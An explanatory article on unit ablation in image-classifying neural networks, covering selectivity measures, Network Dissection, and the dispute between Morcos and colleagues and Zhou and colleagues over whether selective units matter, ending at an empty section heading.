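# Unit Ablation in Vision Networks and the Debate over Selective Units

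## Units, selectivity and ablation

Unit ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher fixes the output of one internal component, called a unit, at a constant (usually zero), runs the network again and records what it now gets wrong. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups did this to networks that classify photographs, and some did it to networks that generate them. They wanted to know how much a network depends on selective units, which respond strongly to one recognisable thing such as a cat, a bed or snow, and they came to conflicting conclusions.

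### How a classifier turns an image into class scores

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. They take an image as a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of filters, each a small block of weights, across the image. At every position it multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces any negative result with zero. Each filter produces another grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the image contains the pattern that the weights match and low or zero values elsewhere. The second layer's filters do the same to the whole stack of first-layer maps, so a number in a later layer can depend on combinations of earlier patterns and on a wider patch of the image.

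AlexNet, a 2012 design used in much of the early work, has five convolutional layers. In the version that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the first layer outputs 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 numbers and the fifth outputs 256 maps of 13 by 13. Two fully connected layers follow, with 4,096 neurons each. A fully connected neuron takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it and outputs a single number that isn't tied to a position in the image. The last layer computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Later designs are deeper. VGG-16, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues analyzed in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which outputs 512 feature maps.

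The weights come from training, in which the network processes labelled images and an optimisation procedure nudges the weights so that the right class scores higher. Nobody specifies what a filter in the middle of the network should detect. The images usually come from ImageNet (photographs of objects, in 1,000 classes) or Places (photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and airfields, in 205 or 365 classes).

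*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) defines a unit as either one neuron in a fully connected layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer. A unit's activation is the number, or the map of numbers, that it outputs for a given image. By this definition, AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units, although it outputs 43,264 numbers.

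Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization, one of two training techniques that recur in the debate, in *Batch Normalization*. It rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one over the small batch of images in the current training step, then applies a learned scale and shift. In a convolutional layer, it applies the same normalization to every position of a feature map. After training, it uses fixed averages instead of the batch's own.

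*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton and Srivastava, 2012) describes dropout, which switches off a random half of the units on each training example so that no unit can be useful only in combination with a few particular others. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that the whole network runs at test time, with smaller weights to compensate for all the units being active.

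### Removing a unit

Ablation resembles dropout but is done after training. Morcos and colleagues clamp a unit's activation to a fixed value for every image and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Ablating a convolutional unit means clamping its entire map. In AlexNet's fifth layer, this sets 169 values that depended on the image to zero. The network is not retrained, so later layers still use the weights they learned with the unit intact.

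They ablate units in activation space rather than in weight space. Activation space has one axis for each unit in a layer, and each image corresponds to a point in it. Ablating a unit removes all variation along that unit's axis. Such an axis is the simplest example of what Morcos and colleagues call a single direction. More generally, a single direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, which corresponds to a slanted line in the space.

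The alternative is to set the unit's own weights and bias to zero, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe doing in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In a plain network the two methods are equivalent, since zero weights and a zero bias give an output of zero. With batch normalization the results can differ. The normalization step still subtracts the unit's stored mean and adds its learned shift, so a unit with zero weights may output a constant other than zero.

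An ablated unit's activation can be set to zero or to another constant. Any constant stops the activation from carrying information about the image, but one far outside the unit's usual range would cause further damage. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the unit's average activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The average did more damage than zero, though one might expect it to do less, and they used zero in all their other experiments.

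Researchers mostly measure the damage from ablation as lost accuracy. The overall accuracy drop is the loss over all classes together, and the class accuracy drop is the loss on one class. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so a large loss on a few classes may barely change it. To study groups of units, researchers use cumulative ablation, removing more and more units in some order and plotting accuracy against the number removed.

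### Scoring a unit by class

To ask whether selective units matter more, one needs a number for selectivity. Morcos and colleagues adapted theirs from neuroscience, where experimenters use similar indices for cells that prefer one stimulus to others. They run the test images through the network and average the unit's activation over the images of each class. For a feature map they average over the positions first. The highest of these class averages is μ_max, and the mean activation across all the other classes is μ_rest. Then:

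selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If a unit's average activation is 8 for pictures of cats, its best class, and 2 for everything else, its selectivity is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit active only for cats would score 1, and a unit with the same average for every class would score 0. The index stays between 0 and 1 because activations cannot be negative after the clipping step.

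The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages. Averages of 80 and 20 also give 0.6, while a score of 0.9 requires the average activation for the preferred class to be 19 times that for the other classes. The index's most obvious fault is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

### Scoring a unit by concept

Class selectivity is also narrower than the everyday idea of a unit that represents something. For example, a scene classifier has a class for bedrooms but not for beds. A unit that responded to beds in any scene would be active for bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so its class selectivity might be only moderate even though a person could quickly see that it responds to beds.

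Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built a method for finding such units. They needed pictures with the concepts already marked, so they merged five existing datasets into one, Broden, with 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies; texture and scene labels cover the full image. The scoring of one unit then goes as follows:

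1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, by interpolation, and keep the region above that level.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie both in the kept regions and in the labelled regions, and divide by the pixels that lie in either. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
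5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of that concept and gets its name.

If a unit's kept regions cover 300 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 500, and they overlap in 200, the union is 600 pixels and the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient because a unit can pass with 95 of every 100 pixels in the union outside the overlap. Some leniency is unavoidable because the kept regions make up half a percent of all positions. Even a flawless detector of something that filled a tenth of every picture would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank.

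When a unit passes the cut-off for several concepts, the method keeps only the best match, so a polysemantic unit (one that responds strongly to several unrelated things) can end up with a single name. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets no name.

Bau and colleagues tested the automatic names by showing raters the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes and asking whether the name described most of them. They included only units that people had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

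The units also respond to different things at different depths. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours and 2 to objects, while 114 of the 194 in the fifth layer responded to objects.

The 2020 version by Bau and colleagues kept a larger share of positions, the top 1%, and replaced the hand labels with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

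In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units were no more interpretable than random weighted combinations of units, which gave reason to doubt that single units deserved special attention. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. They applied a random rotation to the activation space, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units, and scored the new axes in the same way. The rotation lost no information, and a later layer could undo it and classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that layer, at least, units match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do. Training can weaken this effect. An AlexNet with batch normalization had markedly fewer detectors, although its accuracy was slightly higher.

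### Why selective units drew attention

Interest in selective units predates deep learning. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to lines at particular angles, as the review *Wider Than the Sky* recounts. In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin each proposed that some cells respond to far more complex things. Lettvin's imagined example was a cell for one's grandmother, and the idea became popularly known as the "grandmother cell," according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

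In 2005, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* reported something similar in people, describing cells that fired to very different pictures of the same person, landmark or object. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, one cell fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. It also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, so even this textbook example, nicknamed the Jennifer Aniston neuron, was less selective than its name suggests.

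Recording from a cell shows what it responds to, but not whether the animal uses that response. Lesions can test this. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes lesions to MT, an area of monkey cortex in which more than 90% of the cells respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys had to report which way a group of dots was drifting among other dots that moved at random. After a toxin destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT, one monkey needed 3 to 8 times as many dots moving together to judge the direction on the affected side of its visual field, but it could judge stationary stripes as well as before.

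With daily practice, that monkey was back to normal within a week. An ablated network has no such chance to recover. Morcos and Barrett (2018) point out in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that the experimenter can also remove exactly one unit, a precision neuroscientists cannot reach.

The best-known example in machine learning was the "cat neuron". In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether something like a grandmother cell could arise without labels. They trained a nine-layer network on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for the unit that best separated cat faces from other pictures. That unit was about 75% accurate, compared with 64.8% for answering "no cat" every time. The best unit for human faces reached 81.7%. Both units are real detectors, but weaker than the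 cat neuron's fame suggests.

Zhou and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2014, in a scene classifier whose training labels named 205 kinds of place but no objects. They showed crowd workers the 60 images that most activated each unit, with only the active region visible, and asked what the images had in common. In the last convolutional stage they found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, each tuned to a particular appearance. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to the scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). This is consistent with the network developing detectors because they help with its task. But 115 of the 256 units in that stage did not detect objects, and nobody had yet removed a detector to see whether the classifier got worse.

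### The question in dispute

Do units that respond to one recognisable thing matter more to a network than units with no clear meaning?

- Morcos and colleagues answered that they do not, because a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from ablating it.
- Zhou and colleagues, in their 2018 ablation study, answered that they do matter, but for the few classes that depend on them and hardly at all for accuracy over all classes.
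- Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, answered that a network usually encodes a concept in a weighted combination of several units, each of which also helps to encode other concepts.

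## The case that selective units matter no more than others

Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind began by asking why some networks cope with new images while others only memorize their training images. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that an image classifier can fit its training set even when the labels are randomly shuffled. Such a network reproduces the shuffled labels for almost every training image but is useless on new ones. Trained on the true labels, the same design generalizes, meaning that it also classifies new images well. Morcos and colleagues proposed that the memorizing network depends more on single directions than the generalizing one does. If so, networks that generalize well depend little on any one unit, and it is doubtful that a cat unit could matter much to them.

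### Why memorizing should make a network fragile

The argument starts from description length, the size of the shortest complete description of what a network has learned. If a network has found the structure in its data, describing that structure is enough, but a network that has memorized 50,000 arbitrary labels needs something like an entry for every image. The memorizing network has more to store, so it should use more of its capacity and more of its single directions. Disturbing a random direction is then more likely to affect something the network needs.

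Morcos and colleagues offer this as a rough intuition that holds only if the memorizing network uses a non-negligible share of its capacity. A very large network could in principle store all its memorized labels in a small fraction of its units, and most random damage would miss them.

They tested the idea on three networks: a small fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. They made versions of each dataset with different fractions of the labels shuffled. Shuffling kept the number of images per class the same but removed any real link between the shuffled labels and their images.

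The researchers then removed units cumulatively, in ten random orders. They removed units from every layer of the digit network, but only from the last three layers of the other two. They plotted accuracy on the training images because a network trained on random labels scores only at chance on test images. Every curve starts near 100% and ends at chance, so the useful comparison is how soon accuracy falls. In all three designs, it fell sooner in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true ones, though a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall.

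Ablation only tests directions that line up with individual units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's usual variation, which pushes the layer's activations in an arbitrary direction. The memorizing networks again lost more accuracy, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their fragility is not limited to the directions of individual units.

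Shuffled labels are an extreme case, since a network can fit them only by memorizing. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of identical design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The experimenters varied the learning rate to get a spread of good and bad results. The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst.

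To compare all 200 networks, Morcos and colleagues measured the area under each ablation curve, which is large when accuracy holds up as many units are removed. Networks with more generalization error had smaller areas, but the relationship looked more like a jump between two groups than a steady decline. They suggest that training may have found only a few kinds of solution, and note that the trend also appeared within the groups. This is better evidence than the shuffled labels provide, but it is still a correlation. The learning rate could have affected both generalization and fragility without either causing the other.

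### Choosing networks by their ablation curves

If more fragile networks tend to generalize worse, one could estimate how well a network generalizes without setting aside any test images. Morcos and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The first use was early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts to overfit, or improve on its training images while getting worse on new ones. In a network trained on MNIST, the area under the ablation curve began to shrink when training loss and test loss began to diverge. (Loss is the quantity that training minimizes; it penalizes wrong answers and also correct answers given with low confidence.) Over the course of training, the area and the test loss had a Spearman correlation (which compares rankings and runs from -1 to 1) of -0.728. The paper's text attributes this correlation to the MNIST network, but the caption attributes it to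 a CIFAR-10 network, so it is unclear which one produced it. Measurements taken during a single training run also tend to drift together, which makes a strong correlation easier to get than it would be across separate networks.

The other use was choosing hyperparameters, the settings that an experimenter fixes before training. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The area under the ablation curve correlated with test accuracy at 0.914. To imitate a practical search, they drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. It was the most accurate of the 48 in 13% of draws, among the top five in 83% and among the top ten in 98%. Choosing at random would achieve these results in about 2%, 10% and 21% of draws. The chosen network was on average one percentage point less accurate than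 the best available. That is good enough to be useful on CIFAR-10, but they leave open whether the method would work on harder datasets.

### Later tests of the link

Others soon used the ablation curve to measure generalization. *AL2* (2020) applies it to networks trained with an extra penalty on their activations, and the areas under the curves agree with the paper's other measures of generalization. In one comparison, however, two networks performed about equally well, but the one trained with the penalty had the larger area. Either the area reflects a difference in generalization that accuracy does not, or it depends on something besides generalization.

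Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They took 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and set individual weights, rather than whole units, to zero, starting with the smallest. For each network, they recorded the smallest fraction of weights it could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. Networks that needed a smaller fraction tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.65, which means the measure put about 82% of pairs of networks in the right order. The correlation was 0.58 when they removed weights at random.

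The link holds in a broader collection of networks, but two details weaken it. A measure based on margins, the distances between training images and the boundaries at which the network's answer changes, had a correlation of 0.81. When Kuhn and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one setting, the average correlation for weight removal dropped to 0.22. The correlation was 0.70 for networks that differed in dropout rate and close to zero for those that differed in data augmentation or weight decay. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts and also helps it generalize, so much of the overall correlation could come from that one setting. Kuhn and colleagues concluded from a further statistical test that a direct causal link was less likely for weight removal than for margins.

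Tolerance to losing random units can rise while tolerance to losing the units with the smallest weights falls. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31. Ordinary training concentrated the work of one 256-unit layer in the equivalent of about 154 units. When the researchers rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every unit, that figure rose to 254, and the network still learned the same method of addition. Tolerance to random deletion, measured by the area under the accuracy curve, rose from 0.674 to 0.770. But when the researchers removed units starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, the network could lose only 20% of them before accuracy fell below 0.9, compared with 62% after ordinary training. Test accuracy also fell, from 0.998 to 0.976. Modular addition is very different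 from classifying photographs, but here a network clearly became less dependent on single units without generalizing any better.

The order of removal matters just as much in image classifiers. In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) trained 80 VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. For each class, they ablated units in the last convolutional layer, starting with those most active for that class. In this order, the networks that generalized well failed after fewer units were removed than those that generalized poorly. Their explanation is that a network that has learned the features shared by a class needs only a few units to detect them, whereas memorizing individual images takes many. They also built a formula from the ablation curves to estimate the generalization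 gap, and its estimates correlated at 0.979 with the real gaps of the 72 networks used to fit it.

This doesn't contradict the random-order result. Suppose a network relies mostly on 10 of a layer's 512 units to recognise a class. Removing a random tenth of the layer would take out about one of those ten, while removing the most active tenth could take out all of them. The random-order curves show that networks that generalize can do without an arbitrary group of units, but they don't show whether those networks can do without the units that respond most to a class.

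The best later support for the original intuition comes from a study of single images. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images, they searched for the units that mattered most to the network's answer and zeroed them one by one until the answer changed. The search favoured units whose removal would have little effect on other images. Changing the answer required zeroing an average of 5.1 units for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. A memorized answer therefore depends on only a few units, which helps explain why a network that has memorized many answers would fail after fewer ablations. These units differ from image to image, so they need not be selective for any class.

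### Copies, dropout and batch normalization

Dropout switches units off at random during training, which should discourage a network from depending on single units. Morcos and colleagues argue that it does so only up to a point, because a network with spare capacity can protect a memorized answer by storing copies of it.

Suppose that training switches off each unit with probability 0.2 and that three units hold the same information. Dropout removes all three at once with probability 0.2³, or 0.8% of the time, which the network can tolerate. If a researcher later ablates 70% of the units at random, the probability of losing all three is about 0.7³, or 34%. With ten copies, the probability of losing them all would be only 3%, but training doesn't reward the network for making more copies than it needs to withstand dropout during training.

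Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with true or fully shuffled labels, using dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout fraction. Soon after that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly. Those trained on true labels were much more robust, and about equally so at all three dropout fractions. Their extra robustness must have come from learning real structure in the data, since more dropout did not increase it.

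Dropout hindered memorizing, since networks with shuffled labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher dropout fractions. But dropout does not always prevent memorizing. Maini and colleagues found that a network trained with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of its mislabelled images. They also tried reserving a few units for each training image and switching those on only when that image came up. Turning the reserved units off lowered accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%.

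Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization had a stronger effect than dropout on robustness to ablation. They trained four convolutional networks with batch normalization and four without it on CIFAR-10, then ablated feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, later proposed an explanation. The mean that batch normalization subtracts comes from a small random batch, so it varies between training steps and adds noise to every unit. On average, this noise has the same effect as a penalty on a unit's learned scale. The penalty is heavier for units with larger outputs, which pushes units towards equal magnitudes, so that no single one dominates. The theory also implies that the effect weakens as batches grow,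 because the average of a large batch fluctuates less. Luo and colleagues derived this mainly for a single layer whose units behave independently, so it remains a plausible but unproven explanation of the ablation result.

Batch normalization also greatly reduced class selectivity in the CIFAR-10 networks, where many feature maps were highly selective without it. But it increased the mutual information between a unit's activation and the image's class, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. A unit can have high mutual information by helping to distinguish many classes. A typical unit in the normalized networks thus carried more information about class, but less of that information concerned any single class.

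A technique that improves networks also makes them depend less on single units and makes those units less selective. This led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether selective units help networks at all.

### Selectivity and the damage from ablation

The researchers computed each unit's class selectivity, ablated the units one at a time, and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in loss. They could use the loss on test images because all these networks had trained on true labels.

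- In the MNIST network, the correlation was 0.095. Ranking units by selectivity thus accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking by damage. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed.
- In the CIFAR-10 network, it was -0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter *less*. Nearly all of this came from the early layers. In the later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.
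- In the ImageNet ResNet, removing selective feature maps did no more harm than removing the others.

The negative relationship for CIFAR-10 is the least secure of these results, because selectivity rises with depth while the damage from ablation falls, so any comparison across layers mixes the two trends. The absence of a positive relationship is better supported, since it appears in three designs and three datasets. Selectivity did not predict damage even in the late layers, where one would most expect a cat unit to be useful.

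Because the selectivity index underrates units that carry a little information about many classes, Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information. The result was slightly less clear, since mutual information had some relationship to ablation damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but overall it was also a poor predictor of damage. Their negative result therefore isn't limited to units that are selective for a single class.

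Morcos and colleagues also tested indirectly whether selectivity predicts a unit's importance. Earlier research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, had found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights (its L1 norm) predicts how much removing the filter will hurt performance. They reasoned that if selectivity were also a good predictor, it should correlate with the L1 norm. The two measures were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

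This adds less than it seems to, because two measures can each have a correlation of 0.7 with damage and none with each other. Height and training, for example, can both predict how well people play basketball even if tall people don't train more. The lack of agreement rules out only that both measures are *very* good predictors. Later work gives some support to weight size as a measure of importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed the units in the top tenth by absolute weight from two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. Another 20 epochs of training (passes through the training images) did not restore it, whereas the networks recovered from removals in any other weight range. Units clearly differ in importance, as Morcos and colleagues say, but they claim that class selectivity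 doesn't predict which ones are important.

The result was less surprising to neuroscientists than to researchers who had been cataloguing units selective for things like cats. Morcos and colleagues cite several studies in which experimenters could read out what an animal was seeing or deciding from a population of cells that were individually not very selective. A cell whose activity is hard to interpret on its own can still contribute a good deal when later processing combines its signal with others. Researchers have also used ablation outside this dispute. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) used it to challenge linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations and that tend to pick out highly selective units as important.

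### From "no more important" to "harmful"

Morcos and colleagues go further and suggest that highly selective units may harm a network, and that it may be misleading to explain networks by studying such units or by generating the image that activates a unit most.

In the 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues say only that selectivity may be harmful and call for further work. Their evidence is the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it, along with the effect of batch normalization, which lowers selectivity and improves performance. Neither result shows that selectivity is harmful. The correlation means that removing selective units does less damage than removing others, but a unit is harmful only if removing it improves the network. Batch normalization changes training in many ways at once, so lower selectivity could be a side effect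 unrelated to the better performance. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos later ran a cleaner test by training networks directly for or against selectivity.

The warning about misleading methods is better supported. If someone describes what the most selective units in a network respond to, the ablation results give no reason to think that the description covers the units the network relies on most. This is a sound objection to treating a gallery of cat and dog units as an explanation of the network, though the descriptions themselves may be perfectly accurate.

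An important limit, which Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured selectivity for *classes* and not for features such as beds, fur or wheels. They thought the result might extend to features, since one can regard a class as a very abstract feature, but they did not test this. Morcos and Barrett did not keep this distinction in their public account, where they wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones and used "interpretable" and "selective" interchangeably. But a unit that responds to beds in any scene can be easy to interpret without being highly class-selective. The experiments don't show whether such units matter more than others.

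Morcos and colleagues had to address one contrary result about concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had found that networks with more concept detectors did better on a separate task, using the action40 dataset. Morcos and colleagues replied that this result compared detector counts across networks of different sizes and depths. If a fixed share of units become detectors, a bigger network will have more of them, and it may do better simply because it is bigger or deeper. This reply is fair, but it only removes a piece of evidence that concept detectors are important and doesn't show that they are unimportant.

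### Deleting units from fully connected layers

Two years later, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues at Osaka University ran a similar test on two standard pretrained networks, AlexNet and VGG-19 (a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16). *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) concentrates on the two fully connected layers before the class scores, fc6 and fc7, each with 4,096 units. The group deleted one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, and measured the percentage change in loss over 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

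They scored selectivity with nearly the same index that Morcos and colleagues used. Their second measure was sparseness, which is close to 1 for a unit that responds to very few pictures and close to 0 for one that responds about equally to all. The results for the four layers follow.

| Layer | Median change in loss | Correlation of selectivity with damage | Correlation of sparseness with damage |
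|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | +0.053% | -0.43 | -0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | +0.064% | -0.09 | -0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | +0.023% | -0.32 | -0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | +0.030% | -0.10 | -0.13 |

Every correlation is negative, so ablating less selective units did more damage on average. The relationship is moderate in fc6 and very weak in fc7. Most of the convolutional layers also showed a negative relationship. This goes further than the 2018 result, in which selectivity and damage were unrelated in late layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in design or training could explain the discrepancy.

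Some deletions even lowered the loss, which is the kind of evidence that selective units do harm that Morcos and colleagues lacked. In the fc6 layer of AlexNet, this happened with 597 of the 2,048 units in the more selective half, so deletion did not help for roughly seven in ten of them. The improvements were also tiny. Removing the selective unit that Kanda and colleagues use as their example cut the loss by 0.051%, while removing their non-selective example raised it by 0.293%. The paper's title, which says that deleting selective units improves performance, makes the effect sound larger and more general than it was.

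Kanda and colleagues call any unit below the median selectivity "non-selective", but the median in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90. Their example of a non-selective unit scores 0.71, which means that it responded about six times as strongly to its top category as to other pictures. They concede that "relatively non-selective" would be a better name. The comparison is between very selective units and extremely selective ones, so it can't show how much a broadly responsive unit matters.

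The choice of images may also matter. Kanda and colleagues used the five images in each category that the networks handled best. The loss on these images was therefore low before ablation, so a small absolute change could look larger as a percentage. Networks are also most confident on such images, so testing on them may miss damage that would cause mistakes on borderline images.

In their last experiment, Kanda and colleagues tested which mixture of more and less selective units works best. They fixed the number of units in a layer at 1,000, varied how many came from the less selective half, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. If selective units were useless or harmful, accuracy should have peaked with none of them present. Over 50 trials, it peaked with a mixture of the two kinds. The result was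 the same when they divided the units by sparseness or put the dividing line elsewhere.

So a selective unit could look expendable when removed alone, even though the layer needed some units of its kind. Kanda and colleagues found a likely reason when they split the loss by category. Deleting the selective units that seemed harmful overall had made the network worse at those units' preferred categories and slightly better at the rest.

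## The case that selective units matter for particular classes

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring how much ablating units reduced accuracy on each class. They agreed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy drops, but a network with good average accuracy may still have lost much of its ability to recognise a particular class, such as bedrooms.

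### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and Places. They ablated units one at a time and measured accuracy on images held out of training. Their main example is a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on the 365-class version of Places. The images that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

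These figures are compatible because the overall drop is the average of the drops in the 365 classes. Each class has 200 test images, so the 23-point drop on youth hostels means 46 fewer photographs classified correctly. This lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Bedrooms account for another 0.04. A class that went from perfect accuracy to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

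An overall drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes means that the class drops add up to about 73 points. Two classes account for 38 of those, which leaves an average drop of about 0.1 points for each of the other 363. Rounding in the published accuracies could put that average anywhere from zero to 0.2, but removing the bed unit still barely changed accuracy on the typical class.

Other units showed the same pattern. Ablating one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Those classes have little in common except lettering on a pale surface, so a list of classes alone would poorly describe what the unit detects.

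Zhou and colleagues picked these examples, but they also reported results for whole layers. In the convolutional layers they plotted for the Places AlexNet, ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. In the fifth layer, however, more than half of the single-unit ablations lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

They also removed units in groups. For each class, they removed the unit whose loss lowered that class's accuracy most, then repeated the search among the remaining units. Removing five of the layer's 256 units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, from about 51% to around 10%. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference.

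### Predicting the damage

Zhou and colleagues compared each unit's attributes with the drop in overall accuracy when it was ablated and with its maximum class accuracy drop, the loss on whichever class suffers most. Ablating the more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. The signs in their plots are easy to misread because they appear to record a loss of accuracy as a negative number. A positive correlation between selectivity and "drop" therefore means that ablating selective units does less damage, which is how they interpret it in the text.

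The first half of that result agrees with Morcos and colleagues, so the two groups did not disagree about that measurement. Class selectivity and class correlation were the two best predictors of the maximum class drop. Class correlation measures how closely a unit's activation follows the probability that the network assigns to a class. Concept alignment was a weaker predictor, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a unit aligned with a concept contributes to many classes. The L1 norm of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

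They also tried to predict which class would be harmed most by ablating a unit. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights, fitted a linear classifier to the fifth-layer units of three, and tested it on those of the other two. The classifier's input was either a unit's selectivity for every class, its correlation with every class, or its IoU with every labelled concept.

Predictions based on selectivity correctly identified the class most harmed by ablation for 38.1% of units, compared with 38.3% for class correlation and 38.7% for concept alignment. Averaging the three predictions gave 39.1%. A random guess among the 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time.

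The two test networks had only 512 of these units between them, and the four percentages correspond to 195, 196, 198 and 200 correct answers. Zhou and colleagues say that concept alignment did best, but these differences are too small to rank the attributes. More notably, concept alignment did as well as the other two even though it measures a unit's overlap with things like beds and water and uses no information about how the unit responds to each class. Still, all the methods were wrong for about six units in ten. The classifier had only 768 units to learn from, or about two per class, so more training data might have helped.

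### Spreading class information over more units

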